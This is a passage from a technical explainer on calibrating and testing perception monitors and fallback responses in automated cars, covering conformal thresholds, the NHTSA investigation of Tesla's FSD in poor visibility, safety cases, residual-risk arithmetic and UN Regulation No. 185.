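*k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉*

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the developer records 99 drives, keeps the highest score from each and wants a false alarm on at most 5% of drives. Then *k* is 95, so the threshold is the 95th of the 99 scores. If a new drive comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five, which has a probability of 5%. A limit of 1% needs at least 99 drives, and with exactly 99 the threshold is the highest score of all.

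The proof requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Thousands of frames from a few drives don't meet this condition, because frames from the same drive are too alike. Using one score per drive is reasonable if the drives are independent.

The guarantee also holds only on average across drives. If 10% of drives are rainy, a 5% limit allows false alarms on half the rainy drives and none of the dry ones. Separate calibration for rain would fix this, but it needs enough rainy drives. The method gives no guarantee about missed alarms, since it uses no examples of failure.

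The proof no longer applies under distribution shift. A developer who calibrates in summer can't assume that a winter drive is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and a threshold gives false alarms on 1% of frames. If winter raises every score by one standard deviation while perception still works, the rate rises to 9%, or about 3,300 false alarms an hour. A shift that lowers the scores would make the monitor miss more failures. The guarantee therefore fails in the unfamiliar conditions the monitor is supposed to detect. Reweighting the calibration drives can correct for a known change, such as a higher share of rain, but not for one nobody anticipated.

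A detector can raise far more false alarms than its threshold was set to allow. In *RESCUE*, which doesn't concern road vehicles, the researchers set one monitor's threshold for 5% false alarms on validation data, but the actual rate averaged 26.5%.

Other methods limit the chance of any false alarm over a whole period. If a detector has a 1% false-alarm rate per frame and frames are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 400 frames is 98%. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) accumulates evidence over up to 400 steps and keeps the total probability of a false alarm below a chosen limit. The method monitors a barrier certificate, a mathematical function meant to show that a system stays within safe states, and the limit holds as long as the certificate is valid. A carmaker could use this approach for a perception monitor, but would need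 an equally precise definition of normal operation.

Developers can check their calibration in service by comparing the alarm rate with the expected rate for each season, region and software version. A sudden rise could mean that perception has deteriorated or only that the scores have shifted, so developers need to label a sample of the alarms. They also need to label some frames without alarms, because a falling alarm rate could mean that the monitor has begun to miss failures.

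## What the vehicle must do after an alarm

A monitor's alarm protects people only if the vehicle or its driver acts on it. When the system can no longer drive normally, engineers call the response a fallback. The right response depends on what has gone wrong, how much the remaining sensors can detect, and whether a person is ready to drive.

### Choosing a response

| Response | When it helps | Main weakness |
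|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The sensors still work but detect things later, as in fog | Does little for a fully blocked sensor |
| Rely on another sensor | The other sensor can do the same task | Fog weakens cameras and lidar together, and only a camera can read a traffic light |
| Clean the lens | Mud, insects or snow cover the outside of the glass | Has no effect on fog or glare |
| Warn the driver | An attentive person can see or infer more than the system | Takes seconds, and the driver may be in the same fog |
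| Stop | Too little perception remains for driving | The car may block a lane or another vehicle may hit it |

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides automation into levels. At level 2, the car steers and brakes while the driver constantly watches the road. A warning and a lower speed are often enough, provided the driver is watching. At level 3, the driver may look away but has to take over on request, so the car must keep driving safely until the driver does. If the driver needs ten seconds, a car at 110 km/h covers 306 m in that time. A level 4 car drives itself within its design domain and can't count on a driver, so it needs enough working sensors to reach a safe place without help.

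Slowing down is usually the best first response because it does little harm if the alarm is false. Suppose fog cuts the distance at which a car detects obstacles to 50 m. With the wet-road values from the earlier stopping-distance example, the car can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at 65 km/h or less. Slowing gently from 110 to 65 km/h, at 2 m/s², takes about 6 s and 150 m, so the car has to start slowing before the fog is thickest.

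Unnecessary slowing also has risks, but they may be smaller. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA ended its investigation into the braking because it had found little evidence of a hazard. This doesn't show that sudden hard braking in dense traffic is harmless.

Cleaning a camera only works if the cleaner can reach the dirt or moisture. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes condensation between a Tesla camera's lens and its outer cover, which a wiper can't remove. A car should therefore compare the image before and after cleaning, and slow down or warn the driver if the image hasn't improved.

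### Why stopping is not always safe

Suppose a car stops in its lane on a motorway in fog with 100 m visibility. A driver approaching from behind at 110 km/h sees it from 100 m away, takes 1.5 s to react and brakes at 6 m/s². The driver needs 124 m to stop, so they hit the stationary car at about 61 km/h, even on a dry road.

TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two fatal collisions from October 2025, one in Arizona and one in Florida. In each, a Tesla stopped on a freeway in the evening or at night and another vehicle hit it. The report cites records suggesting that a driver-assistance system was active within 30 seconds of each impact. It doesn't establish why the cars stopped, so the crashes illustrate the danger of a stationary car without showing that Tesla's fallback failed.

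A driverless car that stops in the wrong place can also block a fire engine. According to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*, the US Department of Transportation has urged developers to fix driverless vehicles that get in the way of police, fire trucks and ambulances.

Stopping on the hard shoulder or at the next exit is safer than stopping in the lane, but the car needs perception to find the place and steer to it. A developer should work out which sensors the manoeuvre needs and check that the problem that caused the alarm can't also disable them. If all the cameras are blind and the car has no other sensor, braking gradually in its lane with the hazard lights on may be the least bad choice.

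### An architecture with two monitors

Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, propose a way to connect different alarms to different responses. Their design runs several neural networks side by side, for example one for camera images and one for lidar data, and adds two monitors:

- **The function monitor** compares the networks' lists of objects. It considers only a zone around the car, whose size depends on the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance. If the lists differ by more than the hazard analysis allows, a voting component excludes the network that disagrees with the others.
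- **The anomaly monitor** looks for scenes unlike the training data. When it finds one, the car switches to a simpler perception program that uses no neural network. This program groups nearby lidar points and fits shapes to them, such as a rectangle for a vehicle or a cylinder for a pedestrian.

If neither response is enough, the car makes an emergency stop. A remote operator can also change its driving mode or stop it. Either alarm starts a recording that the developers can use for retraining.

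Limiting the comparison to a zone around the car is sensible, because two networks will often disagree about a distant parked car that doesn't matter. Voting is riskier, because two networks that disagree give no majority, and a vote among three could discard a real pedestrian whom only one network detected. A cautious design would slow the car if even one network detected something in its path.

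Aslam and colleagues tested the monitors separately in a car park, using a Volkswagen ID.3. In one test, they put a box with a picture of a car in the vehicle's path. The camera network classified it as a truck, the lidar network didn't recognise a vehicle, and the car made an emergency stop. In the other, a person lay on the road. The anomaly monitor flagged the unusual posture and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the network on the recorded scene, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm.

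This evaluation was qualitative and gives no response times or rates of false or missed alarms. The researchers haven't yet validated the switch to the simpler program. The retrained network succeeded in the same scene that had supplied its new training data. Without an alarm, there was also no emergency stop, so the normal driving software would have to brake for the person. The study doesn't report whether it did.

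The fallback program needs its own tests. A program designed to detect upright cylinders could miss a person lying on the road, even if that person triggered the switch to the fallback. The fallback also depends on lidar, which works less well in fog. A tester should run the fallback alone on every scene that is supposed to activate it.

### Why drivers stop responding to warnings

Suppose a car gives a false visibility warning every ten hours and a justified one every 500 hours. The driver gets 50 false warnings for each real one and learns that ignoring them usually has no consequences. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps, and so does reserving the most urgent signal for when the driver must act. A car could show a small icon while it slows for light fog, and sound a chime only when the driver must take over.

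A quieter warning annoys drivers less but is easier to miss. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, notes that a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked for the reasons and any studies of the effect on drivers. Without those studies, nobody outside Tesla can judge whether the change reduced alarm fatigue or just made drivers less likely to notice the alert.

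Drivers also pay less attention when a system usually works. In a 2024 analysis of Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, NHTSA identified 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path. The agency also described the danger of an inattentive driver meeting a situation that Autopilot can't detect or handle. A fallback that depends on the driver therefore has to work for someone who has driven for an hour without needing to intervene.

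### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Tesla's level 2 system. When the company began switching to cameras alone in 2021, it introduced software to detect when conditions had impaired the cameras. NHTSA is investigating whether this software recognises glare, fog and airborne dust and warns the driver in time.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after reports of four crashes. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more incidents that may be related. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's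 replies revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it, which doesn't mean it would have prevented them.

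Little of Tesla's side of the case is public. According to NHTSA, Tesla said in April 2025 that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the camera degradation caused by glare. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep a presentation on this capability secret, arguing that disclosure would help competitors. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) confirms that one Tesla reply has no public version. Tesla requested confidentiality again in December 2025 for data on 22 reported incidents and in March 2026 for data on eight.

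According to *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026), a federal judge ruled that Tesla's crash narratives and its hardware and software version data qualify as confidential, but that NHTSA had not shown the same for data on the operational design domain.

Tesla's general defence is that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times, as FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self driving tech* reports in connection with a separate inquiry into FSD. That defence matters legally, but if drivers are the fallback, the developer still has to show that they get enough time to take over. NHTSA's letter lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk, including "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes this has less reason to take over when visibility is lost.

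The letter, dated 2 July 2026, contains 24 requests. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them from 12 August to 23 September. The request for the system's recognition and warning times was still due on 12 August. As far as public records show, the case was still open in early December 2026 and there had been no recall. Electrek writes that NHTSA typically completes this phase within 18 months, which would be by September 2027.

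Several important points are not established:

- **How often the failure occurs.** Nine crashes don't give a rate without the distance driven in such conditions. NHTSA also believes that limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.
- **Whether better warnings would have prevented the crashes.** NHTSA suspects that the drivers didn't know the system was impaired, but it hasn't published an analysis of what each driver could see or do.
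- **Which cars have the updated software.** In March, NHTSA did not know this or when Tesla had released the update.
- **Whether photon counting solves the problem.** It might preserve detail in strong glare, but no processing can recover light that fog or dust has blocked.
- **What Tesla knew about radar.** NHTSA has asked for material behind an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers from the title that it shows radar catching what cameras miss, but the document itself isn't public.

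### A time budget for the whole chain

In its letter, NHTSA asks how much time passes from when an obstruction first appears to when the system recognizes it, from recognition to the alert, and from the alert to disengagement. It also asks how long the system takes to decide whether to stay engaged, and whether the car brakes or steers before the system disengages. Testers can turn these questions into a timeline. The example below assumes a car travelling at 110 km/h (30.6 m/s), 2 s for recognition, an immediate alert, 3 s for the driver to respond, and braking at 4 m/s² on a wet road.

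| Event | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Obstruction appears | 0 s | 0 m |
| System recognises it and the alert sounds | 2 s | 61 m |
| Driver brakes and the system disengages | 5 s | 153 m |
| Car comes to a stop | 12.6 s | 270 m |

In fog with 100 m visibility, the car travels more than 100 m before the driver brakes. If a lorry stands 150 m into the fog, the car hits it at full speed. An attentive driver would see the lorry before the 5 s are over, but could not stop from 110 km/h in the remaining 100 m of wet road.

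A faster alert alone can't solve this, because the car would need 208 m to stop even with instant recognition. To complete the whole sequence within 100 m, it could be travelling at no more than 53 km/h when the fog began.

The car can gain more by slowing down while the driver responds. If it brakes at 2 m/s² from the moment of recognition, its speed falls to 88 km/h by the time the driver takes over, and it stops after 219 m instead of 270 m. Most of the 51 m saved comes from the shorter final braking distance.

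The system must not disengage as soon as the alert sounds, because nobody would be controlling the car for the 3 s before the driver takes over. It should keep steering as well as it can until then. But a long interval between alert and disengagement doesn't prove that the warning was early enough. If the alert comes 1 s before a collision, the driver can't take over in time, even if the system would have stayed engaged for another 10 s.

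### Testing the chain on a track

The tester needs an obstruction that starts at a precisely known time. One option is to put a switchable film in front of every forward camera. The film turns from clear to milky within a fraction of a second when the tester cuts its voltage, and the electrical signal marks the start. A bright lamp can imitate sudden glare. Neither the film nor the lamp reproduces real fog, so the tester also needs runs in a fog chamber or on recordings of natural fog.

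Gradual conditions have no obvious start, so the tester can define it as the moment when the car's detection range, measured with a target at a known position, falls below its stopping distance. A system that slows down before that moment does better than one that waits until then and quickly gives an alert.

The tester should use one clock to time the film's signal, the software's internal status, the dashboard display, the sound at the driver's seat, the brake pressure and the speed. The internal status alone isn't enough, because the software may register an alert that the driver never hears over the radio. If the carmaker doesn't give access to the internal status, the tester can still measure the time from obstruction to alert, but can't tell whether slow recognition or a slow warning caused a delay.

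The first runs should be on an empty track, with a safety driver who knows the plan and can brake at any time. Later runs can add a soft target car ahead. The tester varies the speed and the severity of the obstruction, including levels too mild to justify an alarm, and repeats each important case. If 59 independent runs of a case all succeed, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate for that case is below 5%. Another 59 runs without the obstruction would reveal frequent needless warnings or slowdowns.

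Driver response time should be measured in a driving simulator, with ordinary drivers who have used the system long enough to get used to it before the view deteriorates without notice. A safety driver who expects the obstruction won't give a realistic response time. The budget should be based on a slow response, such as the 95th percentile, instead of the average. If a slow driver takes 6 s instead of 3 s, the car covers another 92 m.

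### Simulation, recovery and repeated alarms

In closed-loop simulation, the tester can combine the measured recognition and driver times with hundreds of speeds, fog densities and obstacle positions. The traffic should include vehicles behind the car, because if nothing can hit it from behind, an immediate stop will look like the safest response to every alarm. The tester can then compare the number and speed of front and rear collisions for four responses: warning only, slowing with a warning, stopping in the lane and stopping on the shoulder.

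In some tests, the simulated driver should not respond, so that the car has to intensify the warning, slow down and carry out its final fallback. The tester should also have the driver respond at the last moment, when the car may already be steering towards the shoulder, to check that the handover doesn't cause a swerve.

Developers need to test how the vehicle returns to normal driving after an alarm, because doing so too soon can be dangerous. When the view clears, the car shouldn't accelerate sharply, and the driver must be able to tell whether the system is driving again. In patchy fog, a single detection-range threshold can switch the alarm on and off every few seconds. A developer might instead set the alarm to start when the range falls below 60 m and clear only after the range has stayed above 90 m for 10 s. Fog patches separated by 5 s gaps would then produce one continuous alarm.

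To measure how repeated false alarms affect drivers, the tester can give one group several false warnings before a real one and another group only the real one. If the false warnings lengthen the typical response time from 3 s to 4 s, the car travels 31 m farther at 110 km/h before the driver brakes. The extra second belongs in the time budget, and the developer can also use it to weigh the slower response caused by more false alarms against the benefit of recognising an obstruction sooner.

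## Combining the results in a safety case

Tests of detection range, dirty sensors, delay and alarms produce separate results, and someone has to decide from them whether the car is safe enough to sell. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the safety case called Assurance 2.0, which also records "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false. The developer has to answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Chen and colleagues note that engineers sometimes write the argument to document decisions they have already made. Recording defeaters before testing is more useful, because the developer can still change the tests.

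### A case for the pedestrian-braking example

The earlier example required a car at up to 50 km/h on a wet road to detect a pedestrian in its lane from 40 m, with at least 10 lux, at least 60 m visibility and no more than 20% of the lens covered. The top claim could be that, under these conditions, the risks of hitting a pedestrian and of braking for nothing stay below agreed limits. A short case might look like this:

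| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubts a reviewer should raise |
|---|---|---|
| In familiar conditions, the car detects pedestrians from 40 m | Labelled drives, with separate results for children and half-hidden people | How many independent encounters include a half-hidden child? |
| With degraded sensors, it still does so up to the stated limits, and slows down beyond them | Track tests with damaged parts, corrupted recordings, real fog | Did the developer train on the same artificial fog? Did anyone test a dirty lens at night? |
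| The brakes act within 0.5 s of exposure | Latency on the car's own computer, injected delay | Did the tests include crowded streets and a hot computer? Do late frames come in runs? |
| When a scene is too unfamiliar to trust, the car slows down in time | Kinds of object held back from development, tests from alarm to braking | Does the monitor recognise the object or only the dataset? What if the detector draws no box? |
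| Needless braking is rare | Long road drives | Do the drives cover the bridges, tunnels and seasons that customers will meet? |

Suppose the developer reports a high score in artificial fog, and a reviewer finds that the same formula produced the fog in the training images. The system might not do as well in real fog, and a higher score on the same test wouldn't remove that doubt. The developer would have to test on real fog, restrict the system to clearer conditions or list fog as an open risk.

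The top claim follows from the sub-claims only if the table's rows cover every relevant condition, the ordinary software passed its ISO 26262 checks and the brakes achieve 4 m/s² on a wet road. These assumptions also need support. To find gaps, Chen and colleagues divide the case into requirements, testing and operation, and examine each phase under six headings: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. This can reveal, for example, that nobody calibrated the light meter, but it can't prove that the list of hazards is complete.

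### Multiplying the numbers

The residual risk from one condition is a product of three probabilities:

*risk = P(condition) × P(perception fails in it) × P(monitor then stays silent)*

An alarm that comes too late to prevent the collision counts as no alarm. The illustrative values below are for encounters with a pedestrian in the car's lane. Each encounter belongs to only one row, so the risks can be added.

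| Condition | Share of encounters | Perception fails | Monitor then silent | Risk per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.00081 |
| Degraded sensor | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.00080 |
| Late results | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.00050 |
| Unfamiliar object | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.00060 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | 0.00271 |

Perception rarely fails in familiar conditions, but they contribute the most here because they are so common and the monitor hardly ever detects the failures.

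The estimate in the second row is the least certain. If perception and the monitor each fail in 10% of cases and do so independently, both fail in 1%. But low sun can make both fail at once by dazzling a camera they share. If the monitor misses every perception failure, both fail in 10% of cases, which raises the risk in that row from 0.0008 to 0.008 and the total from about 1 in 370 encounters to 1 in 100.

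A developer might add a fourth factor for a driver who brakes in time. That factor also needs its own evidence, because the sun can dazzle the camera and the driver at the same time.

### Testing for dependence

Testers can measure dependence by running perception and the monitor on the same encounters and counting the four possible outcomes. Suppose they record 1,000 independent encounters in low sun, all strong enough to justify an alarm:

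| | Alarm | Silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian detected in time | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Pedestrian not detected in time | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The perception system and its monitor each fail in 10% of encounters. If they failed independently, both would fail in about ten of the 1,000 encounters. The testers found 40 joint failures, far more than chance would explain. The monitor was silent in 40% of perception failures but in only 7% of the other encounters. The developer should use the measured joint failure rate of 4%, which doesn't assume independence.

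A small sample may not reveal dependence between perception failures and monitor failures. If perception fails only ten times and the monitor misses one of those failures, the measured miss rate is 10%, but the 95% upper bound is 39%.

To find out why perception and its monitor fail together, testers can give the monitor a clean image while perception receives the one with glare. If the monitor now raises the alarm, the shared image was the problem. Testers can check whether shared computing load is the cause by moving the monitor to a separate processor. They should also count failures separately for each level of glare, because two components that fail independently at each level will still tend to fail together when the glare is strong.

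Dependence can also change with the conditions. The likely-error monitor that Dario and colleagues tested on runway images missed 80% of errors on unaltered images but 94% under the heaviest noise. A safety case that used the 80% figure for noisy images would therefore understate the risk.

### What a test without failures can prove

If a system fails with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is approximately

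*p = 3/n*

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the required number rises to about 47,000.

A large number of frames can make a test look stronger than it is. Suppose a developer records 100 drives, each with one pedestrian in view for 30 seconds. At 10 frames a second, that makes 30,000 frames. If the detector finds the pedestrian in all of them, the formula would give a bound of 0.01% on the miss rate if the frames were independent. But frames from the same drive aren't independent, so the developer has only 100 trials and a bound of 3%. If the drives all follow the same road on the same afternoon, they aren't independent either, and the developer has fewer than 100 trials. Each condition in the claim also needs its own trials.

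Dividing the risk into factors and bounding each one separately may save little testing. To reach 1 in 10,000 in low sun, the developer could show that perception fails in at most 1% of encounters and that the monitor misses at most 1% of those failures. Each bound takes about 300 trials, but the monitor's trials have to be perception failures, and at a failure rate of 1% it takes 30,000 encounters to collect 300 of them. Testing in stronger glare would produce failures sooner, but the developer would then have to show that the monitor responds to natural failures in the same way. Two separate 95% bounds also guarantee only 90% confidence that both are correct.

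### Can developers shorten road validation?

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, a June 2025 study by the Technical University of Darmstadt and the supplier Continental, examines how to reduce the road driving needed under ISO 21448. It starts with needless emergency braking, which can cause a rear-end collision. An example in the standard accepts this risk if needless braking is no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. The average distance between those collisions is

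*B = M/A*

where *M* is the distance all vehicles travel in a year and *A* the number of rear-end collisions. With illustrative values of 600 billion km and 100,000 collisions, *B* is 6 million km. Showing with 95% confidence that needless braking is no more frequent takes three times that distance, 18 million km, without a single case. A fleet of 100 cars driving eight hours a day at an average of 60 km/h would need just over a year. A safety factor of two would double the distance.

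The benchmark is strict because most needless braking doesn't end in a collision, but it is also lenient because emergency braking can't prevent all the human collisions in the comparison. The calculation also assumes that events are independent and occur at a constant average rate. A bridge whose shadow makes every passing car brake on sunny mornings would violate both assumptions. Each hazardous behaviour needs its own target, so 18 million km without needless braking would not show how often the car fails to detect pedestrians.

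The Darmstadt study then assessed methods for reducing the distance. It examined whether developers can quantify the reduction, what threatens its validity, which steps of the argument are missing and whether the method works without access to the system's internals. Several methods had potential, but all had missing steps or other substantial weaknesses, and none could fully replace road driving.

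The problem is worse for cars with higher levels of automation, because calculating their target in the same way as for level 2 would give a distance too long for anyone to drive. The study quotes a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving, according to which a similar amount of road driving is appropriate for level 3 as for level 2. A developer who adopts this shorter distance therefore needs other evidence to make up for the driving not done.

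### What ISO/PAS 8800 leaves to the developer

According to Chen and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 covers hazards specific to AI, the component's boundaries and interfaces, the quality and coverage of training and test data, and monitoring during operation. In the pedestrian case, the specification would require the developer to justify the choice of images as well as the network's score.

In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) find that the standard specifies what developers must achieve but not how to verify and quantify it. Developers therefore have to decide how many night images of half-hidden children are enough, how to measure the monitor's dependence on perception and how much residual risk to accept. Two developers could follow the same process and choose very different numbers, so a reviewer should ask for the reasons behind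 each one.

They also interpret the standard as requiring artificial edge cases, which are rare situations near the limits of the design domain. Their method uses one language model to propose scenarios and another to criticise them. A simulator runs the scenarios, and the results guide the next proposals. Like other searches for failures, this can help find hazards the developer overlooked, but it can't estimate how often those hazards occur.

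### UN Regulation No. 185 and the global technical regulation

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two matching texts on automated driving systems, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that UN Regulations bind the countries that apply them, which can include the EU members, Japan and South Korea. It describes GTRs as templates that other countries, including the United States, China and Canada, can turn into national rules.

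Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News had expected this to take about a month. The GTR has no common starting date for road vehicles, because each country must decide how to adopt it. China's own mandatory standard will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, an online archive of vehicle regulations.

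Both texts cover only level 3 and above, so they don't apply to the emergency braking in this example or to Tesla's supervised system. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they rely more on audited company processes, a safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. They require any system they cover to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver".

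Critics with opposite interests agree that this standard is hard to measure. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, objected that the January draft of the GTR defined neither a baseline nor a way to demonstrate equivalence. Consumer Reports (2026) also asked for objective criteria, and for independent assessment so that carmakers don't approve their own arguments. Without a numerical limit, a reviewer who finds a safety case complete has no basis for rejecting it.

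The manufacturer must define the design domain, and the system must handle the domain's boundaries safely, if necessary by reaching a "minimal risk condition" such as a safe stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a proposal for the guidance on safety cases to cover dependencies between conditions and between their values. In the pedestrian example, 60 m visibility may be acceptable at 50 km/h but not at a higher speed.

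The draft covered normal, critical and failure situations, and required that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance argued that this requirement does not allow for obscured sensors, stopping distances and other road users' unpredictable behaviour. The argument about stopping distances is reasonable, because no system can avoid a person who steps out too close to the car. The argument about obscured sensors is weaker, because dirt and glare are foreseeable and the car can slow down. The final version changed some fallback and data-recording provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

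Handing control back to a person remains difficult. In proposals from autumn 2026 listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European safety organisation point out that the text doesn't clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins. They want the system to keep safe control until the handover is complete, and to fall back to a minimal risk condition if the user isn't ready in time.

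Manufacturers have to show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. The draft's requirements also covered the qualifications of people who work with the simulation tools. The Alliance called this too prescriptive and complained that the draft never specified how much validation is enough. Qualified staff can still use an unrealistic fog model, so the developer of the example car should also compare detection distances in simulated and real fog of the same visibility.

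The British government has since found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. A manufacturer who uses only the assessment section as a checklist could therefore miss some requirements.

Vehicles must record safety-relevant data, and manufacturers must monitor performance in service and report to the authorities. According to Consumer Reports, the draft includes three forms of reporting: prompt notification of critical events, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on trends. The Alliance criticised the use of towing as a threshold, because even minor sensor damage may immobilise an automated car.

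The accompanying guidance was still a draft in November. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes the May version as explanations and examples that add no obligations, so the guidance can help interpret the regulation but can't set a limit that the regulation omits.

### Which tests to repeat after an update

A safety case applies to one combination of software, sensors, vehicle and operating conditions. After a change, the developer has to find every claim that depends on the changed part. Typical examples are:

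| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained network | Labelled and corrupted recordings, comparison with the old version, latency, monitor threshold and dependence, selected drives in simulation and on a track |
| New camera or lens | Clean and damaged sensor tests, recordings from the new camera, synchronisation, monitor and fusion tests |
| New windscreen or mounting | Calibration, detection range and position error |
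| New computer | Comparison of the converted networks, latency in crowded scenes, rejection of old frames |
| New alarm threshold | False and missed alarms, response of vehicle and driver |
| Higher speed limit | Stopping distance, required detection range and all tests near the new limit |

If the developer raises the example car's speed limit from 50 to 70 km/h and keeps the same response time, wet-road braking and six-frame rule, the required detection range increases from 40 to 69 m. That is more than the permitted minimum visibility of 60 m, so the developer also has to raise that minimum or make the car drive more slowly in fog.

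A retrained network can perform better on average and still create new dangers. Suppose the old version misses 100 pedestrians in a test set and the new one misses 80. If the old version detected 50 of those 80, the developer should examine these new misses before release, especially any directly ahead of the car.

Past mileage doesn't automatically count for a new version. If the road test takes a year and the carmaker updates the network every month, no version will complete it. The carmaker can partly solve this by running the new version in customers' cars without letting it control anything. If 100,000 cars each drive 40 km a day, they cover 18 million km in four and a half days. This works reasonably well for needless braking, because the developer can check whether the driver had any reason to brake. It is less useful for missed pedestrians, because there is no detection to check.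 A few days of driving also cover only one season.

According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, the new UN rules don't allow systems to rely on learning that changes them while they drive. For retraining between releases, the Netherlands proposed in October 2026 to regulate a company's AI processes, including change control and testing, so that each model update wouldn't need a new approval. This could reduce paperwork, but it wouldn't justify skipping the tests that an update affects.

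### When field data should reopen the case

ISO 21448 requires developers to monitor the system in use and check their estimate of residual risk. The following findings should reopen the relevant claims:

- a crash or near miss with a cause that the case doesn't mention, even if it happens only once;
- more joint failures of perception and monitor than the case assumes;
- a dangerous condition that occurs more often than assumed, such as a lens more than 20% covered in winter;
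- delays longer than those in the tests;
- a clear increase in needless braking.

For the last item, the developer needs a limit that allows for chance. If the case predicts two needless brakings a month across the fleet, six or more would occur by chance in 1.7% of months. Six is therefore a reasonable limit for starting an investigation, although the fleet would reach it by chance at least once in about 18% of years.

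Crash counts alone are a poor basis for comparing systems. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) examines the crash reports that NHTSA requires for automated and level 2 systems. Some reports are incomplete or unverified, several may describe the same crash, and a system that drives more has more opportunities to crash. Consumer Reports therefore wants companies to report the distance driven with the system active, and whether the car had left its design domain. For the pedestrian case, the developer also needs separate distances for driving in fog, at night and with a dirty lens, because total mileage isn't enough to calculate the crash rate in each.

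Near misses provide earlier evidence because they are more common than crashes. The European Commission tested possible indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a US study of people driving their own cars. Distance to the vehicle ahead and time to collision separated crashes from normal driving with AUROCs of 0.883 and 0.832, respectively. An automated car that calculates such indicators from its own perception won't record a near miss with a pedestrian it never detected. Developers can find some of these cases by saving sensor data whenever the driver brakes hard and the system has reported nothing ahead.
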